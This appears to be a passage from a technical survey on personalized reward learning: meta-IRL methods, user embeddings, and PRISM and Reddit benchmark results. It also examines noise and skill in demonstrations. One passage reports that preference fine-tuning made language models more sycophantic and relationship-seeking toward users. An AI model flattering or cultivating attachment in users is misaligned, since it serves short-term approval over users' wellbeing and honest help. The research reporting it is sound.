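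MandRIL's totals don't seem to match its results for the two kinds of task. In familiar houses, it succeeded on 52.3% of pick-and-place tasks and 90.7% of navigation tasks. Judging by the other methods' figures, about half the test tasks were of each kind, which would give MandRIL a total of about 72%, not the reported 77.3%. If the separate figures are right, its advantage over training from scratch is about 6 points instead of 12. The same calculation gives about 80% in new houses. Either way, MandRIL did best on both kinds of task, and its gain was larger on pick-and-place, where training from scratch succeeded 42.4% of the time.

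The other test used small maps in which an agent had to reach one of three game characters or buildings, called sprites, while avoiding the other two. The system was given demonstrations on one map and then had to act on another with the same sprites in new positions. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL lost much less value than the other methods, even with sprites that weren't in the training tasks. Training from scratch caught up with MandRIL at 20 or more demonstrations. Average-gradient pretraining again caused negative transfer, while pretraining on a single task was about as good as a random start.

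### Inferring a hidden context instead

MandRIL changes the reward network's parameters for every new task. An alternative is to keep the parameters fixed and give the network an extra input m, a short list of numbers that describes the task. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) call m a context variable in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*. Their method, PEMIRL, trains an encoder q(m|τ), which estimates m from one demonstration τ, together with a reward f(s,a,m). If some users are hurried and others careful, m might come to represent how much weight each user puts on speed.

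The training demonstrations have no labels, so the method has to discover what m should mean. Without further constraints, the reward network could ignore m and fit one reward to everyone. PEMIRL therefore maximizes

−E_m[KL(p_E(τ|m) ‖ p_θ(τ|m))] + E[log q(m|τ)]

The first term is highest when the reward for each m produces the same distribution of trajectories, p_θ, as the demonstrators with that m, p_E. For the second term, the method generates behaviour from the reward for a given m and checks whether the encoder can recover m from that behaviour. Suppose hurried and careful users are equally common and choose among the usual three routes, with C at (4, 4). The second term is −0.69 if the reward ignores m, because the encoder can do no better than chance, and about −0.01 if each type gets its true reward.

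PEMIRL estimates the first term with adversarial IRL (AIRL), which the earlier table-tennis work also used. AIRL's discriminator and policy receive m as an additional input. For a new task, the encoder estimates m from a single demonstration. The system can then act with the policy it already has or train a new policy on the inferred reward.

Yu and colleagues compared these options in a maze where each task had a different goal. They trained on 100 goals and gave the system one demonstration for each new goal. Then they moved the barrier, so that the demonstrated path no longer worked. The scores depend mainly on the distance from the goal, and closer to zero is better:

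| Method | Original maze | Barrier moved |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 |
| Imitation with a context variable | −6.7 | −28.6 |
| PEMIRL, existing policy | −7.4 | −28.9 |
| PEMIRL, new policy trained on the inferred reward | – | −9.0 |
| AIRL, one reward for all goals | −18.2 | −29.1 |

Copying worked well in the original maze. After the barrier moved, only the new policy trained on PEMIRL's inferred reward came close to the expert. The single AIRL reward failed in both mazes because it was, in Yu and colleagues' word, an "average" over the tasks. In a separate test, removing the second term of PEMIRL's objective lowered its score with the moved barrier from −14.1 to −39.2.

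One demonstration was enough to infer the reward, but training the new policy took 5.4 million simulated steps, compared with 4 million using the true reward. PEMIRL also did better than the alternatives when a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. That test had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, so it measured whether the reward still worked with a different body, not whether the system could infer a new goal.

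### Combining several demonstrations

PEMIRL's encoder looks at one demonstration at a time, so five trips by Alice would give five separate estimates of m. The encoder in SMILe, a method by Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel (2019), in *SMILe*, can combine several. It summarizes a set of demonstrations C in a way that doesn't depend on their order. A discriminator then estimates the probability D(s,a,C) that a step came from the expert for that task, and the policy trains on the reward

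log D − log(1 − D)

SMILe trains the policy to visit the same states and take the same actions as each task's expert. If training succeeds, this reward is zero at every step, so SMILe, like EM-GAIL, produces policies but no reward that could train a new policy.

In one test, a simulated running robot had to match the speed shown in one to four demonstrations, with speeds ranging from 0 to 3. With four recorded runs for each training speed, SMILe had an average error of 0.18, while a version trained only to copy actions had an error of 0.93. The copying version still had an error of 0.47 with 64 runs per speed. Ghasemipour and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to small mistakes that take the robot into situations the demonstrations never covered.

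Adding more demonstrations of the new speed barely helped, since the expert's speed is already clear from one run. Another test required combining demonstrations. Each task had a hidden set of four weights. The robot saw two lists of four numbers, one with a positive weighted sum and one with a negative sum, and had to walk to one of two places to show which list had the positive sum. Given one to eight demonstrations, SMILe chose correctly 68% of the time, while the copying version scored 50%, the same as guessing.

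This test comes closest of any in these papers to inferring someone's reward weights from their choices, but it is much less impressive than matching a speed. The system can identify a goal from one demonstration without combining small pieces of evidence from several choices, as it usually must to learn a person's trade-offs.

*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later built on the same context-variable approach, partly because it can train on data gathered under earlier policies. This saves time, because generating new behaviour for every task after every update is slow.

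### Same features, different weights

Gleave and Habryka had already tried a simpler method on a problem that looks more like personalization. It fits a separate reward θ_i for each task but pulls it towards the mean θ̄ of all the tasks' current estimates. For each task, it maximizes

log P(demonstrations | θ_i) − (λ/2) ‖θ_i − θ̄‖²

This is the same as a Gaussian prior centred on θ̄ with variance 1/λ in every direction, so λ controls how much the tasks share.

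The test used a nine-by-nine grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Of the two metals, only silver had value under reward A, only gold under reward B, and both under reward A+B. Dirt, grass and lava each kept the same value across all three rewards. The learner received 1,000 trajectories for each of two rewards and a few for the third.

With two trajectories for the third reward, the method found a near-optimal policy in all five runs. Fitting that reward alone took at least 50 trajectories, even in the best run. A pooled fit did well when the target was A+B, since someone who likes both metals is happy with either. When the target was A or B alone, the pooled fit never earned a positive total, no matter how many of the target's trajectories it received. Without any trajectories from the target, all the methods failed on A and B, so the method was learning from the two trajectories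 it saw.

This is good evidence that users with different weights can share data without sharing a reward, although the demonstrators were simulated. But the learner estimated a reward for each cell instead of a weight for each feature, and it was tested on the same grid as the demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that the learned preferences would carry over to another map. Gleave and Habryka also compared three values of λ on this grid and used the best one, 0.1, in the main test. With 20 trajectories, all three values were near-optimal, so the choice mattered mainly when data were scarce.

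They also tried meta-learning neural-network rewards with Reptile, which runs several ordinary training steps on a task and then moves the starting point part of the way towards the result. Unlike MandRIL, Reptile does not differentiate through those steps. The task was to drive a simulated car to one of two flags on opposite hills.

When the correct flag was always on the same side, a few demonstrations were enough with or without meta-learning, so meta-learning had little to improve. When the correct flag could be on either side, ordinary AIRL often failed even with 100 demonstrations. The meta-learned version failed too, because Reptile can find a good starting point only if the inner training makes progress.

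### From robot tasks to people

MandRIL, PEMIRL and SMILe were trained on tasks with different goals, not on users who weigh the same goals differently, and this is their main weakness as evidence about people. Every sprite task had the same penalties (8 for an obstacle, 2 for grass and 1 for dirt), and only the sprite to reach changed. MandRIL never had to distinguish someone who always avoids grass from someone who would cross it to save time.

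Goals are often easier to infer than weights. A trip that ends at the cup is strong evidence that the agent wanted the cup, but a choice between routes usually fits a wide range of weights, as in the earlier braking example. The demonstrations also came from computed policies, so they lacked most of the inconsistency we would expect from people. MandRIL had about 1,000 training tasks in each test, whereas only 28 students rated the table-tennis robot.

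Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalize and Guide* that meta-IRL usually needs to interact with every training environment, but often only recordings are available. Their robotics method uses the recordings to train a network to detect whether a step fits the demonstrated task, so the robot practises only in the new task's environment. A second part of the reward guides the robot back when it strays from what the expert would do. The method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average in mazes, block stacking and other manipulation tasks, 24.7 percentage points above the best competing method for each task.

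This would be useful for personalization, since we may have recordings of many drivers without being able to recreate their trips. But the tests still used different robot tasks. The method also trains its network to reject steps from other tasks, which makes sense when one robot is stacking blocks and another is opening a drawer. But much of what a careful driver does would also suit a hurried driver.

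Language-model researchers have trained systems to adapt to individual users, though from comparisons between responses instead of demonstrations. *FSPO* (2025) treats each user as a separate meta-learning task and puts a few of the user's earlier choices in the model's prompt. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead learns a shared starting point for users' reward models, much as MandRIL does for tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) is closer to PEMIRL, with an encoder that uses a few choices to infer a distribution over a new user's weights on a shared set of base rewards. Unlike a single estimate, the distribution also measures how uncertain those weights are.

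*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested adaptation on 28 volunteers. The system learned its reward features from synthetic data, then inferred each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%).

This is direct evidence that a system can adapt usefully to real people from a small amount of data. But the personalized responses were rewritten versions of the originals, and rewriting them to suit the average user might also have helped. Comparing them with rewrites for the average user, or with rewrites based on another volunteer's weights, would isolate the effect of each person's own weights.

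For real demonstrations, a single reward fitted to several people's data can already be hard to improve on. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) tested this kind of maximum-entropy reward on ten pairs of people driving next to each other. It left out one pair at a time, fitted the reward to the other nine, and used it to rank possible three-second movements for the missing pair. The movement closest to what the driver did had an average rank of 0.898, where 1 is the top and 0.5 is chance. The averages for individual pairs ranged from 0.848 to 0.934.

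One reward transferred well to new drivers without adaptation. We can't tell whether the remaining errors came from personal preferences, noise or missing features. The study gives a baseline of 0.898, which a personalized method would have to beat on a driver's later movements after learning from the earlier ones.

### Users unlike those in training

Even the robot tests give little evidence about unusual users. In SMILe's speed test, the training speeds ran from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and the test speeds were halfway between them. The test targets in its navigation test were also halfway between training targets. MandRIL's new sprites and houses were a harder test of recognizing objects and places, but not of inferring unfamiliar preferences. Similarly, a user who was not in the training data may still want much the same things as the users who were.

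The two approaches may fail differently for an unusual user. With MandRIL, more demonstrations and gradient steps can move the reward further from its starting point, although a bad starting point could still cause negative transfer. With PEMIRL, the encoder has to represent each user by an m, which a fixed reward network turns into a reward. If all the training users cared at least somewhat about speed, there may be no m that produces the reward of a passenger who doesn't care about it at all, and more trips by that passenger wouldn't change that.

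## Does personalizing beat one shared reward on real people's preferences?

Most of the tests so far used simulated users or a few dozen people. The largest tests on real people involve language models, because chatbot developers already collect many choices between responses. But testing personalization also requires knowing which choices came from the same person, and many data sets don't record this. *PEARL* (2026) notes that Chatbot Arena, the largest such collection, contains only anonymous votes.

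The main exception is PRISM, for which 1,500 people in 75 countries chatted with 21 language models in 2023. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each participant typed an opening prompt, saw responses from up to four models, and rated them on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the top-rated model, and the participant rated two new responses at every turn. Researchers usually pair the responses and treat the higher-rated one in each pair as the chosen one.

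In the other common test, Reddit TLDR, hired annotators chose between two summaries of a Reddit post. It covers fewer people but has much more data on each. Researchers typically keep 40 annotators, who made about 3,750 comparisons each.

### What a comparison reveals

The usual model is Bradley-Terry again, but each user u has a separate reward r_u(x,a) for response a to prompt x. Given two responses, the user picks the one with the higher reward 73% of the time if the rewards differ by 1, and 65% if they differ by 0.6. Learning from comparisons is simpler in one respect than learning from demonstrations, because the reward scores a whole response at once and there is no need to work out what an optimal planner would have done.

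But each comparison gives much less information than a driver's trip. A trip contains dozens of decisions among all the options available on the road, while a comparison is a single choice between two options that someone else supplied. It can't reveal a preference about something that hardly varies between those options. For example, the PRISM models had instructions to keep responses under 50 words, so we can learn little from the data about who likes long answers.

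Suppose half of all users like blunt answers and pick the blunter response 60% of the time, while the other half pick it 40% of the time. A shared reward can't use bluntness to predict which response a user will pick. A system given the user's type would be right 60% of the time. If it has to infer the type from four earlier comparisons, it will infer correctly 65% of the time and be right on only 53% of new comparisons. Its accuracy rises to 55% with ten earlier comparisons and 58% with fifty. So personalization may gain only a few points even when users really disagree and the system is told exactly what they disagree about.

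### Five ways to represent a user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent a user by an embedding z, a list of numbers that a network infers from some of the user's choices. Their method, VPL, maximizes

E_z[log P(choices | z)] − KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

where q is the network's distribution over z and p is a fixed prior. The first term rewards embeddings that explain the user's choices, and the second penalizes embeddings that stray from the prior. Like the encoder in PEMIRL, VPL needs no retraining for a new user. Poddar and colleagues also had to deal with the scale of the rewards. Choices don't determine it, so the learned rewards can be much larger for some users than for others, which makes it harder to train one policy to serve everyone. They therefore train the reward in a way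 that keeps it within fixed bounds.

*PAL*, by Chen and colleagues, represents each user as a mixture of prototypes. In one version, each prototype is an ideal point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two prototypes has an ideal point 30% of the way from the first to the second, and responses closer to that point get a higher reward. This can represent someone who prefers medium-length answers, which a weighted sum of features that include length can't do, because longer answers would always get a higher reward or always get a lower one.

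*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does use a weighted sum. It keeps the reward from the first section, w_u · φ, but φ is now a short list of base rewards that LoRe learns from everyone's choices. Each base reward is a linear function of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model computes for the response. The user's weights can't be negative and must sum to one. For a new user, LoRe keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the weights.

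SynthesizeMe uses a language model to write a description of the user, called a persona. The model reads the person's earlier choices and reasons about what might explain them. The persona then goes into the prompt of the model that judges new responses. A recorded talk on the method, Mindstone's *SynthesizeMe*, points out that other kinds of choices would work too, such as which of two products a shopper clicked on. The user could read and correct a persona, unlike an embedding.

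Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, uses a weighted sum of just two base rewards and learns the starting weights by meta-learning. The inner step changes only the user's weights, and the outer step updates the starting weights and the base rewards. The method also gives more influence to users it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's loss L in the outer step by

1 / (1 + exp(−(L − τ)/0.5))

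where τ is the median loss in the current batch. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. This could help people with unusual preferences, but a person who chooses carelessly also has a high loss.

### The results on PRISM and Reddit

*One Adapts to Any* compares all five methods with a single Bradley-Terry reward for everyone. On PRISM, it keeps the 1,287 users with at least six conversations. Half of them take part in training, and the other half are new users who supply some choices for adaptation. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons each method predicted correctly, averaged over users. The Reddit TLDR results use 150 training comparisons per annotator.

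| Method | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 reward model, no further training | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| One shared Bradley-Terry reward | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| VPL | 64.3 | 67.8 |
| PAL | 61.5 | 66.5 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4 | 68.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling on Skywork V1 | 64.9 | 69.3 |
| Meta Reward Modeling on Skywork V2 | 65.3 | 69.7 |

Most of the baselines, including the shared reward, use embeddings from Skywork V1, though SynthesizeMe uses a Llama model. Meta Reward Modeling scores 64.9% on PRISM with V1 and 65.3% with V2. The V1 score is the fair one to compare with the shared reward, because V2 is a better reward model even without further training. It is half a percentage point higher than the shared reward's score, which means one more correct prediction, on average, for every twenty users with ten test comparisons each. The paper marks only the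 V2 results as significantly better than the best baseline, and it has no shared reward trained on V2 to compare them with.

(The shared reward's score may be slightly too high. It is 64.3% for users in the training set and 64.2% for new ones, and the average of two equal groups can't be 64.4%. Correcting this would raise the gain to about 0.6 points.)

Personal weights may explain little of even this gain. *One Adapts to Any* reports that using two base rewards instead of one improved the results only slightly. With one base reward, a user's weight can't affect which response scores higher unless the weight is negative, so nearly everyone gets the same predictions.

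The published settings also suggest that the weights barely move. On PRISM, each user gets one step of the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, so it would move each weight by about 0.001. The example in the code released with *One Adapts to Any* takes five such steps. Changes this small would rarely alter a prediction unless the starting weights are also tiny or the base rewards nearly cancel. Accuracy for new users did rise as they supplied more examples, so adapting seems to help somewhat. The paper's ablations don't include a version with the same starting weights but no personal step, which would show how much adapting helps.

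On Reddit TLDR, Meta Reward Modeling beat the shared reward by 1.2 points and LoRe beat it by 0.5. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) instead split 21 of the annotators into two groups and gave each group its own reward model. The two models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, while one model for all 21 scored 52.1%. All three scores are so close to chance that we can learn little from the comparison about whether the groups are real.

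### Larger gains that didn't hold up

Some of the original papers reported much better results. The abstract of *PAL* reports that on Reddit TLDR, its method was 1.7% more accurate than the previous best method for annotators in the training set and 36% more accurate for new ones. In the 2026 comparison, PAL did worse than the shared reward for both kinds of annotator.

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe scored 71.0% on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a shared reward. If correct, this would be strong evidence for personalization, especially as each user had supplied fewer than four examples on average. However, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, ran LoRe themselves and got lower accuracies. They report that the LoRe team told them privately that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the published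 figures. The 63.0% in the 2026 comparison is also far below the original result.

### The worst-served tenth

A system can have a good average accuracy and still serve some users badly. *One Adapts to Any* therefore ranks users by their test accuracy and averages the lowest tenth. On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling scored 37.9% for these users, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the other methods scored lower. The paper concludes that existing methods perform poorly for users with atypical preferences.

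But selecting the users with the lowest scores also selects for bad luck. Suppose a system's true accuracy is 65% for every user, and each user has ten independent test comparisons. About 2.6% of users will get three or fewer correct predictions, and another 6.9% will get exactly four. The lowest-scoring tenth will average 37.4%, even though the system's true accuracy for them is also 65%.

The number of test comparisons per user matters a lot here. The next table gives the scores that chance alone would produce with different numbers of comparisons, again assuming everyone's true accuracy is 65%.

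| | Worst tenth | Worst fifth | Worst half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Reward Modeling, new users | 37.9% | 43.9% | 53.2% |
| Chance, 4 comparisons each | 21.2% | 32.3% | 46.1% |
| Chance, 10 comparisons each | 37.4% | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| Chance, 15 comparisons each | 42.8% | 47.6% | 55.3% |

*One Adapts to Any* doesn't report how many comparisons it tests each user on. With four each, as in the original LoRe experiment, the worst-scoring tenth of users would have scored far lower than they did, and real differences between users would lower that score further. *PEBS* (2026) extracts 26,876 pairs from 1,391 PRISM participants, or about 19 each. *EXACT* (2026) gives a similar average of 19.5, with as few as ten for some users. Half of each user's data goes into the test, so about ten comparisons seems likely. With ten, chance reproduces all three results to within half a point.

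Chance also explains the results of a weaker version of the method. Without meta-learning, average accuracy for new users fell to 63.1%, and accuracy for the worst tenth fell to 36.1%. If every user's true accuracy were 63.1%, chance would put the worst tenth at 35.7%.

This doesn't prove that the system serves everyone equally well. The median user in Eldagla and colleagues' PRISM test had 15 test comparisons. If the same holds here, users' true accuracies would need a standard deviation of around nine percentage points to explain the worst tenth's score of 37.9%. With ten comparisons, there is less room for real variation, because a standard deviation of ten points would bring the worst tenth down to 33%.

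A better test would identify the worst-served users from half of their test comparisons and score the system for those users on the other half. If their low accuracy was due to chance, it would return to about 65%. If it stayed near 38%, the system would be predicting the opposite of their preferences more often than not, and reversing its predictions would serve them better.

### Why are the gains so small?

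The most obvious explanation is the shortage of data on each user, and the example of blunt answers shows that such a shortage can hide real disagreement. But if that were the whole explanation, people who supplied more data should benefit more from personalization. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on a sample of 200 users from Community Alignment, a data set with 15,000 participants from five countries. The sampled users had a median of 225 comparisons each.

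Their method adds a personal deviation δ_u to shared weights and penalizes large deviations, much as a population prior does. Setting every δ_u to zero after fitting the model changed accuracy by 0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the personal part contributed nothing measurable. The result was similar when they included only users with at least 200 or 250 comparisons, and when they removed the penalty.

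They also tried adapting to 60 new users. With five comparisons, the personal weights were 1.2 points less accurate than the common ones. With more comparisons the gap closed, but the personal weights were never more accurate.

The methods themselves may be weak. On Community Alignment, LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training comparisons but only 61% of new ones, so it had largely memorized what people chose. It did worse than the existing reward model it started from. Eldagla and colleagues' method did three points better than that model, but all of the improvement came from the weights shared across users. One personalized method can therefore outperform another just by learning a better shared reward.

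To check whether their method had missed real differences between users, they added an artificial personal preference to the PRISM embeddings. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of comparisons per user, so the method can find personal preferences in this much data if they are strong and appear in the embeddings in a simple form. But because they added the preference directly to the embeddings, they didn't test whether the embeddings lack information about users' real preferences. The embeddings come from a reward model trained to predict what people in general prefer. If that training discarded information about, say, political tone, no set of weights could recover a user's taste for it.

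People may also agree on which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a pair of answers from PRISM to the question of who is president of South Africa. One names Jacob Zuma, who had left office, and the other correctly names Cyril Ramaphosa. Nearly everyone would choose the second. The 21 models in PRISM ranged widely in quality, so many comparisons are probably like this and leave little room for personal taste.

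Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because a shared reward that captured it should be right much more than 64% of the time. The reward model in *PEBS*, a different language model fine-tuned on PRISM, also scored 64.0% on new users. Since two different models reached about the same accuracy, the limit may lie in the data.

Noisy choices would produce such a limit. If people pick the response they really prefer 70% of the time, even a perfect model of each person can't score above 70%, and people would repeat their own choices only 58% of the time. PRISM's ratings make this worse when two responses score almost the same, since a small slip of the slider can reverse their order. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to drop pairs that differ by less than 10% in quality.

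People also differ in how noisy their choices are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) models this with one reward for everyone and a rationality parameter that depends on the person's background. If users differ only in this way, the best prediction is the same for all of them. Personal weights then can't improve accuracy, and fitting them to a few erratic choices can easily reduce it.

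A shared reward can also do well when people want different things, because it depends on the prompt as well as the response, and PRISM users write their own prompts. Kirk and colleagues point out that prompts partly sort users by preference. Someone who asks for a proof probably wants more rigour than someone who asks for a bedtime story, and a shared reward can learn this without knowing who is asking. In the example of three routes, by contrast, every user had the same options, so nothing in the input separated hurried users from careful ones.

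A lack of data is the least convincing of these explanations on Community Alignment, where users with hundreds of comparisons gained nothing from personalization, but it remains plausible on PRISM. The results are consistent with users broadly agreeing about quality, with a good deal of noise in the data and personal differences that are either small or not captured by the embeddings.

### When disagreement is built in

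Personalized methods do much better on simulated users than on real ones. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10–25% over existing methods on language data with conflicting preferences. The next table compares two kinds of simulated user with real users. The first and last rows use Eldagla and colleagues' method, the PersonalLLM row uses LoRe, and the other two use Meta Reward Modeling on V1.

| Data | Shared reward | Personalized |
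|---|---|---|
| 60 simulated personas with opposing tastes | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse simulated users | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, similar simulated users | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Reddit TLDR, real annotators | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| PRISM, real users | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| Community Alignment, real users | 67.0% | 67.0% |

In the first row, all the personas judge the same pairs of responses, and for 37% of the pairs at least two of them choose differently. A shared reward can't predict both choices, so the gain of 39 points shows how much personalization can help when users clearly want different things.

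PersonalLLM builds its users from ten existing reward models. Bose and colleagues gave each simulated user random weights on these ten rewards, with nearly all the weight on one of them in the very diverse setting. The user then compares the best and worst of eight responses and always chooses the one with the higher reward. The setting suits LoRe because each user's reward is a weighted sum of a few shared ones. Even so, a shared reward scored 86.4%, since the ten reward models often agree about which response is best and which is worst. VPL and PAL scored 86.5% and 85.7%, so neither meaningfully improved on the shared reward, even with such diverse users.

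If the preprocessing bug didn't also affect these simulated results, they support LoRe for users who disagree in the way it assumes, but we can't use them to estimate how often real users disagree that way.

### Asking the users themselves

Predicting old choices is also only a stand-in for the real aim of giving people responses they like better. Data sets can't contain users' opinions of responses generated after the users took part. Many studies ask a language model to judge these instead, as *EXACT* does for ten PRISM users.

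Kirk and colleagues went back to the people. They recruited 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries, two years after the first study. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters
- the same model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM choices
- a version fine-tuned in the same way but with an embedding for each user
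- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant

The fine-tuning method trains the model directly to make chosen responses more likely, without a separate reward model. In the personalized version, each user's embedding is a weighted mix of shared components, much like the weighting in LoRe. The embedding is placed before the prompt as ten learned tokens.

Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the ordinary model and to the one with the descriptive prompt, but the personalized model was only marginally better than the one trained on everyone's choices. The earlier test, in which 28 volunteers compared personalized responses with GPT-4o's, did not include a version tuned to the average user. Kirk and colleagues did include one, and it accounted for most of the benefit, though their method and participants were different.

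The delay may have hurt personalization, since the embeddings reflected choices people had made two years earlier. Those choices were also between very short responses from older models. But the test favored personalization in one respect, because every participant had already supplied data. A new user would have received a generic embedding.

Fine-tuning also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. People preferred these traits in a session of under an hour, but Kirk and colleagues warn that the traits could do harm over a longer period. A personalized reward that predicted these choices perfectly would encourage the same behaviour.

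The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in much the same order as the real ones did. They were far worse at predicting an individual's preferences, and agreed with that person's judgements much less often than the person did when asked again. A developer could therefore use simulated users to find out which model is most popular, but not whether a personalized model suits the person it was built for.

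## How can different objectives be told from noise, skill or circumstances?

People can behave differently even when they want the same thing. One person may choose more erratically than another, have less skill, overlook something that matters to them, or act in circumstances that the data don't record. Any of these can lead a personalized method to give two people with the same objective different weights. If the system then plans with those weights, it treats people's mistakes as what they want.

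### Erratic choices

Choices depend on the rationality parameter β and the weights w only through their product, so a method that fixes β at 1 estimates βw. Suppose two users both have weights of (0.9, 0.1) on speed and comfort, and choose among routes that score (10, 0) for A, (0, 10) for B and (4, 4) for C. A reliable user with β = 1 takes A 99.3% of the time, while an erratic user with β = 0.2 takes A 64% of the time, C 23% and B 13%. The fitted weights are (0.9, 0.1) for the reliable user and (0.18, 0.02) for the erratic one. The erratic user's fitted weights are smaller only because that user chooses less reliably. Both users still give speed nine times as much weight as comfort, so we can compare the direction of their fitted weight vectors but not their length.

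Grouping people by the distance between their fitted weights would put an erratic careful user with the erratic hurried user, even though their priorities are opposite. The erratic careful user's weights would be (0.02, 0.18), only 0.23 away from the erratic hurried user's, while the two hurried users are 0.72 apart. Dividing each weight vector by its length first avoids this. But when someone chooses almost at random, a few trips are weak evidence about the vector's direction too.

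### Clumsy or indifferent?

A poor driver can look like someone who doesn't mind collisions. Suppose drivers squeeze past a parked van, and the model treats each pass as a choice between clearing the van and hitting it. If hitting it carries a penalty c and β is 1, the probability of a hit is 1/(1 + exp(c)). A skilled driver who hits the van once in 100 passes then appears to have a penalty of 4.6, and a novice who hits it once in ten appears to have one of 2.2, even if both dislike collisions equally and the novice is just worse at judging distances.

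The error comes from treating an accident as a choice. If the model instead included each driver's own chance of hitting the van, the difference in skill would appear in the transition probabilities and not in the reward. We could then learn about the penalty from decisions that take little skill. Suppose the novice can wait for the gap to widen, and squeezing past now would save time worth 0.3. With a 10% chance of a hit, a penalty of 4.6 costs 0.46 on average, so a novice who minds that much should wait. A penalty of 2.2 costs only 0.22, so a novice who minds less should go. (An overconfident novice might go either way, because what matters is the risk the driver believes in.)

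We usually don't know people's skills or beliefs, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation of their behavior isn't enough to separate these from their preferences. Skill can also change during data collection, so *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning the task.

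### Methods that attribute every difference to skill

Much of the work on imperfect demonstrators assumes that they all have the same reward. This assumption rules out personalization, but it lets a method learn a lot from demonstrators who are individually not very good.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, start with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. For each demonstrator, they find all the rewards under which the shortfall stays within the limit, then keep only the rewards that fit everyone. In one test, demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how much value the truly best policy would lose under the learned reward. This loss fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. For a maximum-entropy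 fit to the same data, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method kept rewarding the detours that most demonstrators took.

In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The method trained a small language model to score responses. With all five demonstrators, the model scored a correct response above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

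We can apply the same idea to the three routes, with weights that sum to one. Always taking A is optimal if the speed weight is at least 0.5, and always taking B is optimal if it is at most 0.5. If we allow no shortfall, only a speed weight of 0.5 fits both a hurried user who always takes A and a careful user who always takes B. If we allow each of them a shortfall of 2, any speed weight from 0.4 to 0.6 fits both, but that range excludes their true weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Two competent people with opposite priorities therefore look like two people who share an average objective and pursue it slightly badly.

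The method can sometimes reveal the conflict. With C at (6, 6), A is optimal only for speed weights of at least 0.6 and B only for weights of at most 0.4, so without an allowance no single reward fits both users. But Kim and colleagues suggest tuning the limits when their true values are unknown, and raising the allowance to 1 would hide the conflict, because a weight of 0.5 would again fit both users.

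In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate each demonstrator's skill without knowing it in advance. They define expertise as the share of a demonstrator's steps that come from one optimal policy, and assume that the rest come from one worse policy. If one person's expertise is 0.9 and another's is 0.1, and both supply equally many steps, an optimal step is nine times as likely to come from the expert. A network that learns to predict who took each step can therefore learn which steps are good. The method alternates between scoring the steps and updating the estimates of everyone's expertise.

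The tests used simulated robots and six demonstrators, who each supplied 5,000 steps. When the demonstrators' expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the reported error in estimating it was below 0.004. When it ranged only from 0.05 to 0.15, the errors were between 0.03 and 0.13, about as large as the values. The method then corrected many of its mistakes during further training, as the robot practised the task.

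The method can also mistake good behaviour for bad and vice versa, because the data show only that there are two kinds of behaviour. Pan and colleagues fix this by asking an expert to check up to five steps, though one is usually enough. With hurried and careful users, however, the method could treat A as optimal and label hurried users experts and careful users incompetent. If the person checking the steps prefers comfort, the labels would be reversed. The method would then be measuring how well users' behaviour matches that person's taste rather than how skilled they are.

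A ranking of the demonstrators lets us learn from the worst as well as the best. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, look for weights that give higher-ranked people higher scores, with the widest possible gaps between ranks. For example, less successful drivers who take other roads show how much worse those roads are, which we can't learn from an expert who always takes the best one.

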